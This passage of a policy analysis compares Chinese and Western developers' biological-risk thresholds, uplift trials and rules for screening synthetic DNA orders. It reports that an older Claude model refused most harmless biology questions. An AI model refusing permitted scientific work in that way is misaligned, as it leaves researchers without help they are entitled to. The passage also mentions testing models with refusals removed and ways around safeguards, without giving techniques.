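Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft Framework 3.0, describes an oversight system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said at a press briefing on 15 September that China was continually improving its laws, policies and ethics rules to prevent the misuse of AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

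Brian Tse of Concordia AI describes the official view similarly. He told AFP, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that Beijing sees AI as more like electricity or the car, very useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". The comparison is partly apt, because governments made both technologies much safer without banning them. Standards can also cover technical detail that a general law cannot.

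The main objection to the Chinese system is that it has no public, binding limit for a model's biological ability. Regulators of cars and electrical equipment use mandatory, measurable limits, and a car has to pass particular tests before the manufacturer can sell it. The yellow lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed in 2025 are voluntary, and the company pledges contain no measurable limit. A regulator could have a confidential threshold, but developers and outside scientists could not check whether it was sensible.

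Even Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said when discussing Framework 3.0 that compliance testing still needed work. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he points to a lack of regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data, find hidden weaknesses in open-source components and measure the strength of safety guardrails. If routine guardrail tests are still missing, a regulator cannot yet learn much from the spot checks Li describes about whether a model would refuse a dangerous biological request.

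Guidance in China can become binding quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect within about nine months after that. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. But biological limits are harder to set than labelling rules, which are easy to define and check. They require agreement on which tests to use, how much help is too much, and whether to remove the model's refusals before testing. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one.

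A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 conversation, said that the Chinese government had put AI safety on its agenda but had not made up its mind about it. This seems to fit the evidence. The warning in Framework 2.0 is quite specific, which suggests that Beijing has not dismissed the danger, but there is no firm duty to act on that warning.

China's work on new rules is most advanced for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is in preparation, and Tse expects it to be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The national standard could matter for biology if it limits what an agent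 may do with laboratory software or automated equipment, but it would do less about chatbots that only give advice.

A general AI law could go further. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reports that no official draft has appeared. Academics have written their own drafts. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated regulator, set separate obligations for foundation models (the large general models on which developers build other products), and require licences for high-risk AI activities. Licensing would let the regulator require a biological test before a model's weights are made public. The regulator would need a defensible passing score for that test, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers say they do not yet have one.

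## How Chinese and Western developers' biological safeguards compare

Western developers don't have an agreed passing score for biology either. The largest ones mostly define their thresholds in words, by what a person could do with a model's help. Some add safeguards once they can no longer show that a model falls below the threshold. The companies wrote these thresholds themselves and can change them.

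### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic first switched on stronger biological protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that this was a precaution. The model had done so well in tests that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, though Anthropic had not shown that it could. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content.

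Two months later, Chen and colleagues had the same kind of doubt about most of the models they tested in Shanghai. Unlike Anthropic, which owned its model, they could not act on that doubt before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company now uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which could do more harm than known ones. A model reaches this threshold if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

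Anthropic (2026) judged in September that Claude Opus 5.5, its leading general-release model, should count as CB-1 but did not reach CB-2. It also treats the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and the small, fast Haiku 5.5 as CB-1. If even a small model warrants this precaution, some open-weight models of similar general ability may well warrant it too, although general ability is only a rough guide to biological ability.

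### From a threshold to a release decision

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1.

With the thresholds already defined, Anthropic began by testing the model. It did much of the biological testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version, not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden some of the model's ability. Chen and colleagues tested models with refusals in place, and CAISI did the same when it assessed GLM-5.2.

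Anthropic then compared the results with the levels it had set for "notable capability". On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 level. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions with images and which the Shanghai team had been unable to obtain. Experts averaged 0.22. The model was unreliable on a third test, which concerned the checks on synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the score indicates whether a design would work.

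These scores don't establish whether the model has reached CB-1. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident either way, but it still applies the safeguards.

The CB-2 decision was harder because the evidence conflicted. In one automated test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unnamed function and then design better ones. Anthropic compared it with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The model's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of human scores, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human score.

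Human experts who worked with the model were less impressed. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The testers found that it rarely produced new ideas, sometimes misreported the literature, and wrote over-optimistic plans with errors that only a specialist would notice.

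In one exercise, however, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

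This evidence makes the company's decision about whether its model can replace scarce specialists look closer than the experts' ratings alone would suggest. It does not show that the model had reached CB-2, since there were only five teams, the task was defensive, and planning a project is much easier than completing one.

Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the weaknesses its testers found kept the model below CB-2. In its June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, it had called the same finding for the previous model "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out how much the finding depends on labour-intensive human testing. A threshold about replacing experts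 probably requires human judgement, which is hard for outsiders to repeat.

The CB-1 rating determined the basic safeguards, which include the classifiers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Because the model was close to CB-2, Anthropic also restricted some dual-use research that the narrower filters would have allowed. It did the same for Opus 5.5, but not for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5.

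These restrictions hinder scientists. An older Claude model refused most of SafeSci's harmless biology questions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets vetted biologists use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, but a small laboratory that doesn't know about the programme, or can't prove what research it does, still gets the restricted version.

Anthropic then released the model in two versions, and the biological findings affected who could use each one. It published a system card with the release and relies on a longer risk report from August for its overall assessment. The public version of that report omits some sensitive material.

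### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI also sets its thresholds by capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical ability as one of its "Tracked Categories", with two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a High system before deploying it. The company has applied the High classification in biology since July 2025, beginning with ChatGPT Agent, again as a precaution.

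OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company did targeted red-teaming for advanced biology before releasing the model in April 2026. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted users announced in May 2026 to help selected developers prepare for pandemics and biological attacks.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's thresholds can slow it down is from cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in that area. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It also strengthened Astra's protections before release. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay, but not what it would do after a similar result in biology.

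The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of OpenAI's misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A threshold that requires "safeguards" does not distinguish between a filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests and one that blocks 99.9%.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one, much like the yellow and red lines in Shanghai's framework. Its September 2025 framework has a CBRN level for models that would help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. This did not mean the model had reached the critical level.

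Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company will not release a model it rates as high risk until it has reduced the risk, and will stop developing one it rates as critical. It reserves these ratings for models that would contribute to specific catastrophic outcomes. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, the company's models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This limit is easier to check than Anthropic's descriptions but, like the refusal tests used in Shanghai, it does not measure what a model can do once someone gets past its refusals.

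Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven developers. It lists one such trial from Anthropic and none from the other four Western companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) or the two Chinese companies (DeepSeek and Zhipu AI).

### How independent reviewers score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. None of the companies was Chinese, though some were from outside the West, such as G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

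Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and a company might do more or less than it promises. They also compared a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their rules. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it does a third of what safety requires. The scores cover all severe risks, so they do not rank companies' biological safeguards.

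The companies could do much better by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion, which would give a company a score of 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven scored zero on internal audits. Many of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider", which leave room for discretion on decisions as important as pausing development.

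Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines for biology are more specific because they are numerical, but its researchers have not yet linked those numbers to a real increase in danger.

### Testing whether AI helps people

In Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The assisted group used Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet.

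Writing a good plan doesn't show that someone can carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic had also run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people performed basic procedures, and found no evidence of uplift from Claude. Even the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought. Eight participants are far too few to settle the matter, so Anthropic helped sponsor a larger study.

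*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. Three core tasks represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

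Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This one-person difference could easily be due to chance.

This null result is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

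The researchers learned more from the separate tasks:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance |
| Same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant, but one of several comparisons |
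| Progress through 22 smaller steps | Ahead on 21 | Ahead on one | Suggests that AI helped people get further |

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These models most likely give these users a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so its result deserves less weight than a planned one.

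The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But people who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so encouraging them to use it more might not have helped.

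The trial also makes the written benchmarks look less alarming. Participants could use models from the same families that Chen and colleagues tested in Shanghai, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Those two had beaten human experts at finding errors in written protocols, yet beginners with access to them were no more likely to complete the core tasks. A beginner often doesn't know which question to ask or when an answer is wrong, though an expert may.

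Anthropic and OpenAI added their 2025 safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give significant help. The trial, whose participants used models from that period with the safety classifiers switched off, could not rule it out either, so it does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Its participants were also beginners, half of them from outside biology, while CB-1 covers people with a scientific degree and groups working together.

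The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended, and the other models they used were all older or barely newer. Current models do much better at tasks involving biological sequences, where the participants' models often failed. They can also use specialised software that the participants would have had to operate themselves. People have also had another year to learn to use AI. All of this suggests more uplift today than in 2025.

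On the other hand, a better model cannot give someone manual skill, and the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models, preferably with more participants or easier intermediate goals, to find out how much has changed. The trial also included no Chinese models, so a repeat that included some could show whether a downloadable model helps beginners as much as a closed one.

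### Three kinds of organisation

The table compares Shanghai AI Laboratory with Chinese companies and Western developers. The Western column mainly describes Anthropic and OpenAI, whose practices are the most developed, so it makes Western developers look more alike than they are.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese companies | Western developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Numerical yellow lines for biology; no number for the red line | Tencent mentions a threshold but gave no figure at launch; none known from the others | CB-1 and CB-2 at Anthropic; High and Critical at OpenAI; other definitions elsewhere |
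| Tests | Mostly written benchmarks, plus attempts to get past safeguards | Tencent reported a biology result; little or nothing known from the others | Private tests and expert red-teaming; trials with people at Anthropic |
| Safeguards | Recommends them to developers; its own Intern models often answered harmful requests | Trained refusals, which users can remove from open-weight models; filters on some hosted services | Trained refusals, real-time filters, account monitoring and vetted access |
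| Outside testing | SafeSci tested two Intern models, in collaboration with the laboratory | CAISI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others tested some models, mostly after release | Specialist firms and government institutes tested some models before release |
| Effect on release | The framework calls for suspension in the red zone but binds no other developer | None known for biology | Safeguards come first; some versions go only to vetted users |
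| Disclosure | Scores and methods for many companies' models; less about its own | Sparse for biology | Detailed system cards from some companies, with sensitive parts withheld |

Some of these differences exist because the organisations do different jobs. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tests other developers' models, it does roughly what CAISI or SecureBio does. It is not responsible for monitoring DeepSeek's users or delaying a Qwen release. It compares well with CAISI and SecureBio on openness, because outsiders can obtain most of its test questions and recalculate its scores. The advantage of CAISI's private questions is that developers cannot train their models on them.

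The laboratory develops its own Intern models, so it can decide what to release. Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Mini did poorly on SafeSci's harmful biology requests, but the laboratory is not known to have published a zone for either model or changed a release because of a biological result. This is a substantive difference, because the laboratory wrote a framework that it could apply to its own products.

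Part of the gap between Chinese and Western companies' safeguards comes from how they release their models, and it would remain even if every company cared equally about biological risk. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so most of Anthropic's safeguards would not work for them. An American company that released open weights would have the same problem.

But a company that releases open weights can still set a threshold, test a model without its refusals, and publish the overall result. Moonshot published this kind of information about hacking when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The absence of similar information about biology therefore reflects what companies have chosen to do or disclose.

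### Shared concerns and different consequences

Both sides appear to be studying the same risks. Chen and colleagues used American benchmarks, and their threat scenarios cover both known and new biological agents, as Anthropic's two thresholds do. They also worry about novices and skilled groups for much the same reasons as Anthropic. The two sides' methods are more alike than the politics might suggest, so scientists in the two countries could probably understand and criticise each other's results without much difficulty.

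It is largely true that only some companies act on the results of their biological risk tests. Anthropic has added filters in response to a finding, while no Chinese company has publicly described doing the same for biology. Tencent comes closest, but it rated Hy4 as low risk, so the launch did not show what the company would do after a bad result.

The Western record is also weaker than a simple contrast would suggest. Anthropic has released several models that it treats as CB-1, relying on its safeguards to keep the risk low. Its biology thresholds have therefore determined what protection a model needs more than they have slowed development. That may be the right approach if the protection works, but Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, so outsiders have to trust it about much of the evidence. Anthropic says that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have tested its models before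 release, under voluntary agreements.

A developer's country matters less than whether its test results affect its release decisions. A Chinese company that tested a model without safeguards and delayed releasing the weights after a bad result would be doing more than a Western company with a long framework and no such test. So far, only a few companies have publicly shown that their test results affect their releases, and all of them are American.

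### Commitments that can change

Most of the Western thresholds are voluntary, and the companies have revised them. *Section 2*, an online guide to one of Anthropic's system cards, explains that the February 2026 version of the company's responsible scaling policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk. The change is defensible because the CB-2 evidence shows how artificial a sharp threshold can be. But an overall assessment gives a company more freedom to decide that the risk is acceptable.

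Anthropic later changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier version focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but helping a team of experts sounds easier than replacing the best specialist in the field. Anthropic also said in June that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it is fair to ask whether the model would have passed under the old wording.

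OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. A Chinese open-weight release could in principle be such a case, and OpenAI's own filters would then do less good. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that measure their risks relative to competitors, and they found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation.

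These frameworks are starting to come under regulation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to its AI Office. California requires large frontier developers to publish theirs, and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit both sets of rules and includes risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

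These laws go further than any public Chinese rule on a model's biological risk, but they still leave much to the developer's discretion. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would violate the law in California. It would be much harder to penalise a company that promised only to take "appropriate" measures than one that promised to test for biological risk and then didn't.

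## Screening orders for synthetic DNA across borders

The developers' thresholds help only when a person uses a model that has safeguards. Synthesis screening works whichever model the person used, because it checks orders for custom DNA or RNA and the customers who place them. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, describes obtaining synthetic DNA as the moment when digital ideas become physical reality.

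Screening DNA orders is the most concrete area in which China and Western countries could coordinate. Shanghai AI Laboratory's July preprint and the heads of the largest American AI companies already support making it mandatory. It also requires little from AI developers, since DNA suppliers and their customers do most of the work.

### How a supplier checks an order

A laboratory usually orders DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence it wants. A supplier that screens orders checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. It also uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins are called sequences of concern.

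If the software flags an order, a person reviews it. Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier then investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Human review matters because a match doesn't prove bad intent. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a virus.

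The supplier also keeps a record of the order. If something dangerous gets past the first check, investigators can later use the record to trace it to its source, and customers who know this may be less willing to order it.

Comparing orders with a database works best when a threat resembles something already in it. Gammack warns that AI can produce sequences less like those found in nature, which makes the comparison less reliable. In the screening study that David Relman praised, researchers found a gap of this kind but did not show that the designs would be dangerous. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared in October 2025. Such updates need continued funding.

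### Why one lax supplier matters

Screening costs suppliers money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away, so suppliers that don't screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, calls this a collective action problem. Every responsible company would be better off if all of them screened, but each has an incentive to screen less.

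The damage from one lax supplier is also out of proportion to its size, because a person planning harm is likely to seek it out. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants, by 2030, more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order. That would stop most buyers who picked a supplier at random, but not those who knew which suppliers were lax.

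Monrad and colleagues therefore set a separate goal, which they call strategic ambiguity. Rules and public disclosures should leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it protects people only while the information stays hidden. Getting the remaining suppliers to screen orders would be more durable.

Companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen orders voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Sentinel Bio's 80% target counts companies rather than capacity, so it may still be far from being met. A few large companies could account for most of the capacity while many small ones do no screening.

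### American rules

Screening in the United States began as a private effort. Researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private groups had developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The government issued guidance for double-stranded DNA in 2010 and broadened it in 2023, partly because laboratories can convert one type of genetic material into another (Federal Register, 2023).

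In April 2024 the White House issued a framework requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement took 18 months.

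Meanwhile, supporters of screening turned to Congress. The signatories of an open letter of 4 June 2026 include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. They ask for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and of orders for the machines that make them. They also want suppliers to verify customers and keep records. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, gives the full text and list of names.

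The signatories disagree about AI in general. They include Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and the letter describes the evidence on present-day biological risk as "genuinely mixed". They argue that DNA synthesis was a weak point long before chatbots existed, so the case for screening does not depend on how capable AI becomes. Executives from DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa also signed. They would benefit if their competitors had to bear the same costs, but their support suggests that companies that screen orders find it manageable. The signatories ask only for American rules, and none of them represents a Chinese AI developer or DNA supplier.

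Senator Tom Cotton introduced the main bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), on 29 January 2026, but Congress has not passed it. It would direct the commerce secretary to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it would also set up a testing environment for biosecurity tools at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and order a review of gaps in federal oversight.

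The White House acted first. It released its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify:

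- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the individual units of DNA or RNA) through a screening system that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The main change is that suppliers can no longer simply declare that they comply. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and red-team both the screening systems and the suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of approved suppliers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

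The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals that take no federal money. Suppliers that serve only these customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they may be the ones that most need a rule. NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. A law would also be harder to undo than the policy, which a future president can revise.

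Drew Endy of Stanford University, who signed the June letter, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only within the United States. 王 (2026) reports both comments in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper.

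### Chinese companies and Chinese law

About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, so a minimum screening standard without China would leave out a large number of suppliers. Their share of the world's synthetic DNA production could be higher or lower, because the figure counts companies rather than sales.

China has no mandatory national system for screening synthetic DNA orders, ChinaTalk reports. The Biosecurity Law binds synthesis companies, and ChinaTalk says a few of its sections could plausibly be read as calling for screening. But companies can't easily tell from those sections which sequences to check, how to verify a customer or when to refuse an order. It is unconfirmed whether any ministry is drafting a dedicated rule.

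A government department could probably add synthesis machines, and perhaps the genetic material of listed organisms, to the bioterrorism control lists under Article 62 of that law. It would be harder to tell suppliers how to recognise that material in an order and to check that they do.

Some large companies already screen under a private agreement. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which suppliers founded in 2009, requires its members to screen orders and customers. ChinaTalk names two China-linked members, BGI Bio-Solutions, which joined in 2017, and GenScript. The consortium had 40 members from ten countries in 2025, according to Diggans (2025) in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*. James Diggans chairs the consortium's board and works for Twist Bioscience.

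The consortium's members share a screening protocol, a database of restricted pathogens and a form for reporting suspicious orders, and they meet monthly to discuss worrying cases. Chinese and American companies have therefore already agreed on much of what a shared minimum standard would contain. But the consortium cannot fine members or force other companies to join, and it has not yet decided how to fit the new American policy into its protocol.

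ChinaTalk suggests that China could have an advantage in checking customers because it already verifies the identity of most of its population. Identity checks would help detect false names, but they would not show whether a customer has a suitable laboratory or a good reason to order a particular sequence. They would also do little to screen foreign customers.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

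European rules are also moving from voluntary to mandatory screening, at different speeds. The European Commission proposed making screening mandatory in its Biotech Act in December 2025. The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024.

| Place | Measure | Who has to screen or buy from screened suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued November 2026; full effect October 2027 |
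| United States | S. 3741 | Gene synthesis companies | Bill |
| China | Biosecurity Law | No explicit duty to screen orders | In force since April 2021 |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Suppliers | Proposed December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody; compliance is voluntary | Published October 2024 |

American screening rules may spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This incentive could work well for a European company with many American university customers, but it would have less effect on a Chinese supplier that sells mainly at home. The United States is also restricting Chinese biotechnology companies, and a supplier that expects to lose its American customers anyway has little reason to seek American approval.

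### What a shared minimum would need

To share a minimum standard, countries need to agree on what every supplier must do and have some way of knowing that suppliers do it. Their laws do not need to be identical.

The obvious starting point is ISO 20688-2, a 2024 international standard for producing synthetic genes and controlling their quality, which includes biosecurity screening. Hopkins recommends aligning American requirements with ISO standards. Beijing would accept these more easily than American rules because China takes part in ISO's work. But ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so each government would still have to make the standard binding on its own suppliers, including those that sell only to private customers.

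Suppliers would also need a common list of sequences of concern. Otherwise, a supplier in Shenzhen could in good faith approve an order that a supplier in San Francisco would stop. NIST is preparing an American list, and the consortium has its own database. Governments could begin with the pathogens and toxins they already control and leave each country free to add more. They would need a procedure for updating the list, since scientists regularly revise their understanding of which parts of a pathogen are dangerous.

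Two screening programs can use the same list and still differ in what they catch, so governments would need to test compliance. NIST's planned red-teaming is one model, and the consortium already has a working group on test sets. Much of this testing can be done without making any DNA, since a test of the software can end when the program flags or clears the order. Each country could test its own suppliers using an agreed method and share the pass rates. Testing the human review is harder because it requires checking how staff respond to a questionable customer.

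The most delicate part of screening across borders is sharing information about suspicious orders. A customer refused by one supplier can try another, which may not know about the refusal. But an order can reveal what a drug company is working on, and many flagged customers will be innocent. Few suppliers would want a foreign government to see their customers' names and sequences.

Suppliers could report only the cases that human review fails to resolve to a contact point in their own country. The contact point would keep the customer's name and the full sequence to itself, and share only the general type of concern, the date and a coded identifier for the customer. If the same code appeared in two countries, officials could request more information through ordinary legal channels. A neutral body would probably have to compare the codes, because a government that held all of them could encode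 the names of people it was interested in and search for matches.

### Cost, machines, secrecy and mistrust

Some suppliers will object to the cost of screening. Checking customers costs more than the software, for which AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free and open-source options, including the Common Mechanism from the non-profit IBBIS. ChinaTalk argues that screening can't be a serious burden if the largest suppliers do it voluntarily, but large companies can spread the cost over many orders and have more of a reputation to protect. A small supplier may find it much harder. Governments could meet this objection by paying for shared tools and their upkeep, which would cost little compared with a pandemic. For the United Kingdom, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimates that each £1 spent on screening would prevent £3.50 in losses.

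A related worry is that strict rules would make a country fall behind in biotechnology. ChinaTalk argues persuasively that a short delay for a small share of orders would hardly change the outcome, because ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years.

Benchtop synthesisers are a more serious problem because they make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The new American policy requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to 王, Gronvall points out that the requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for old ones. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

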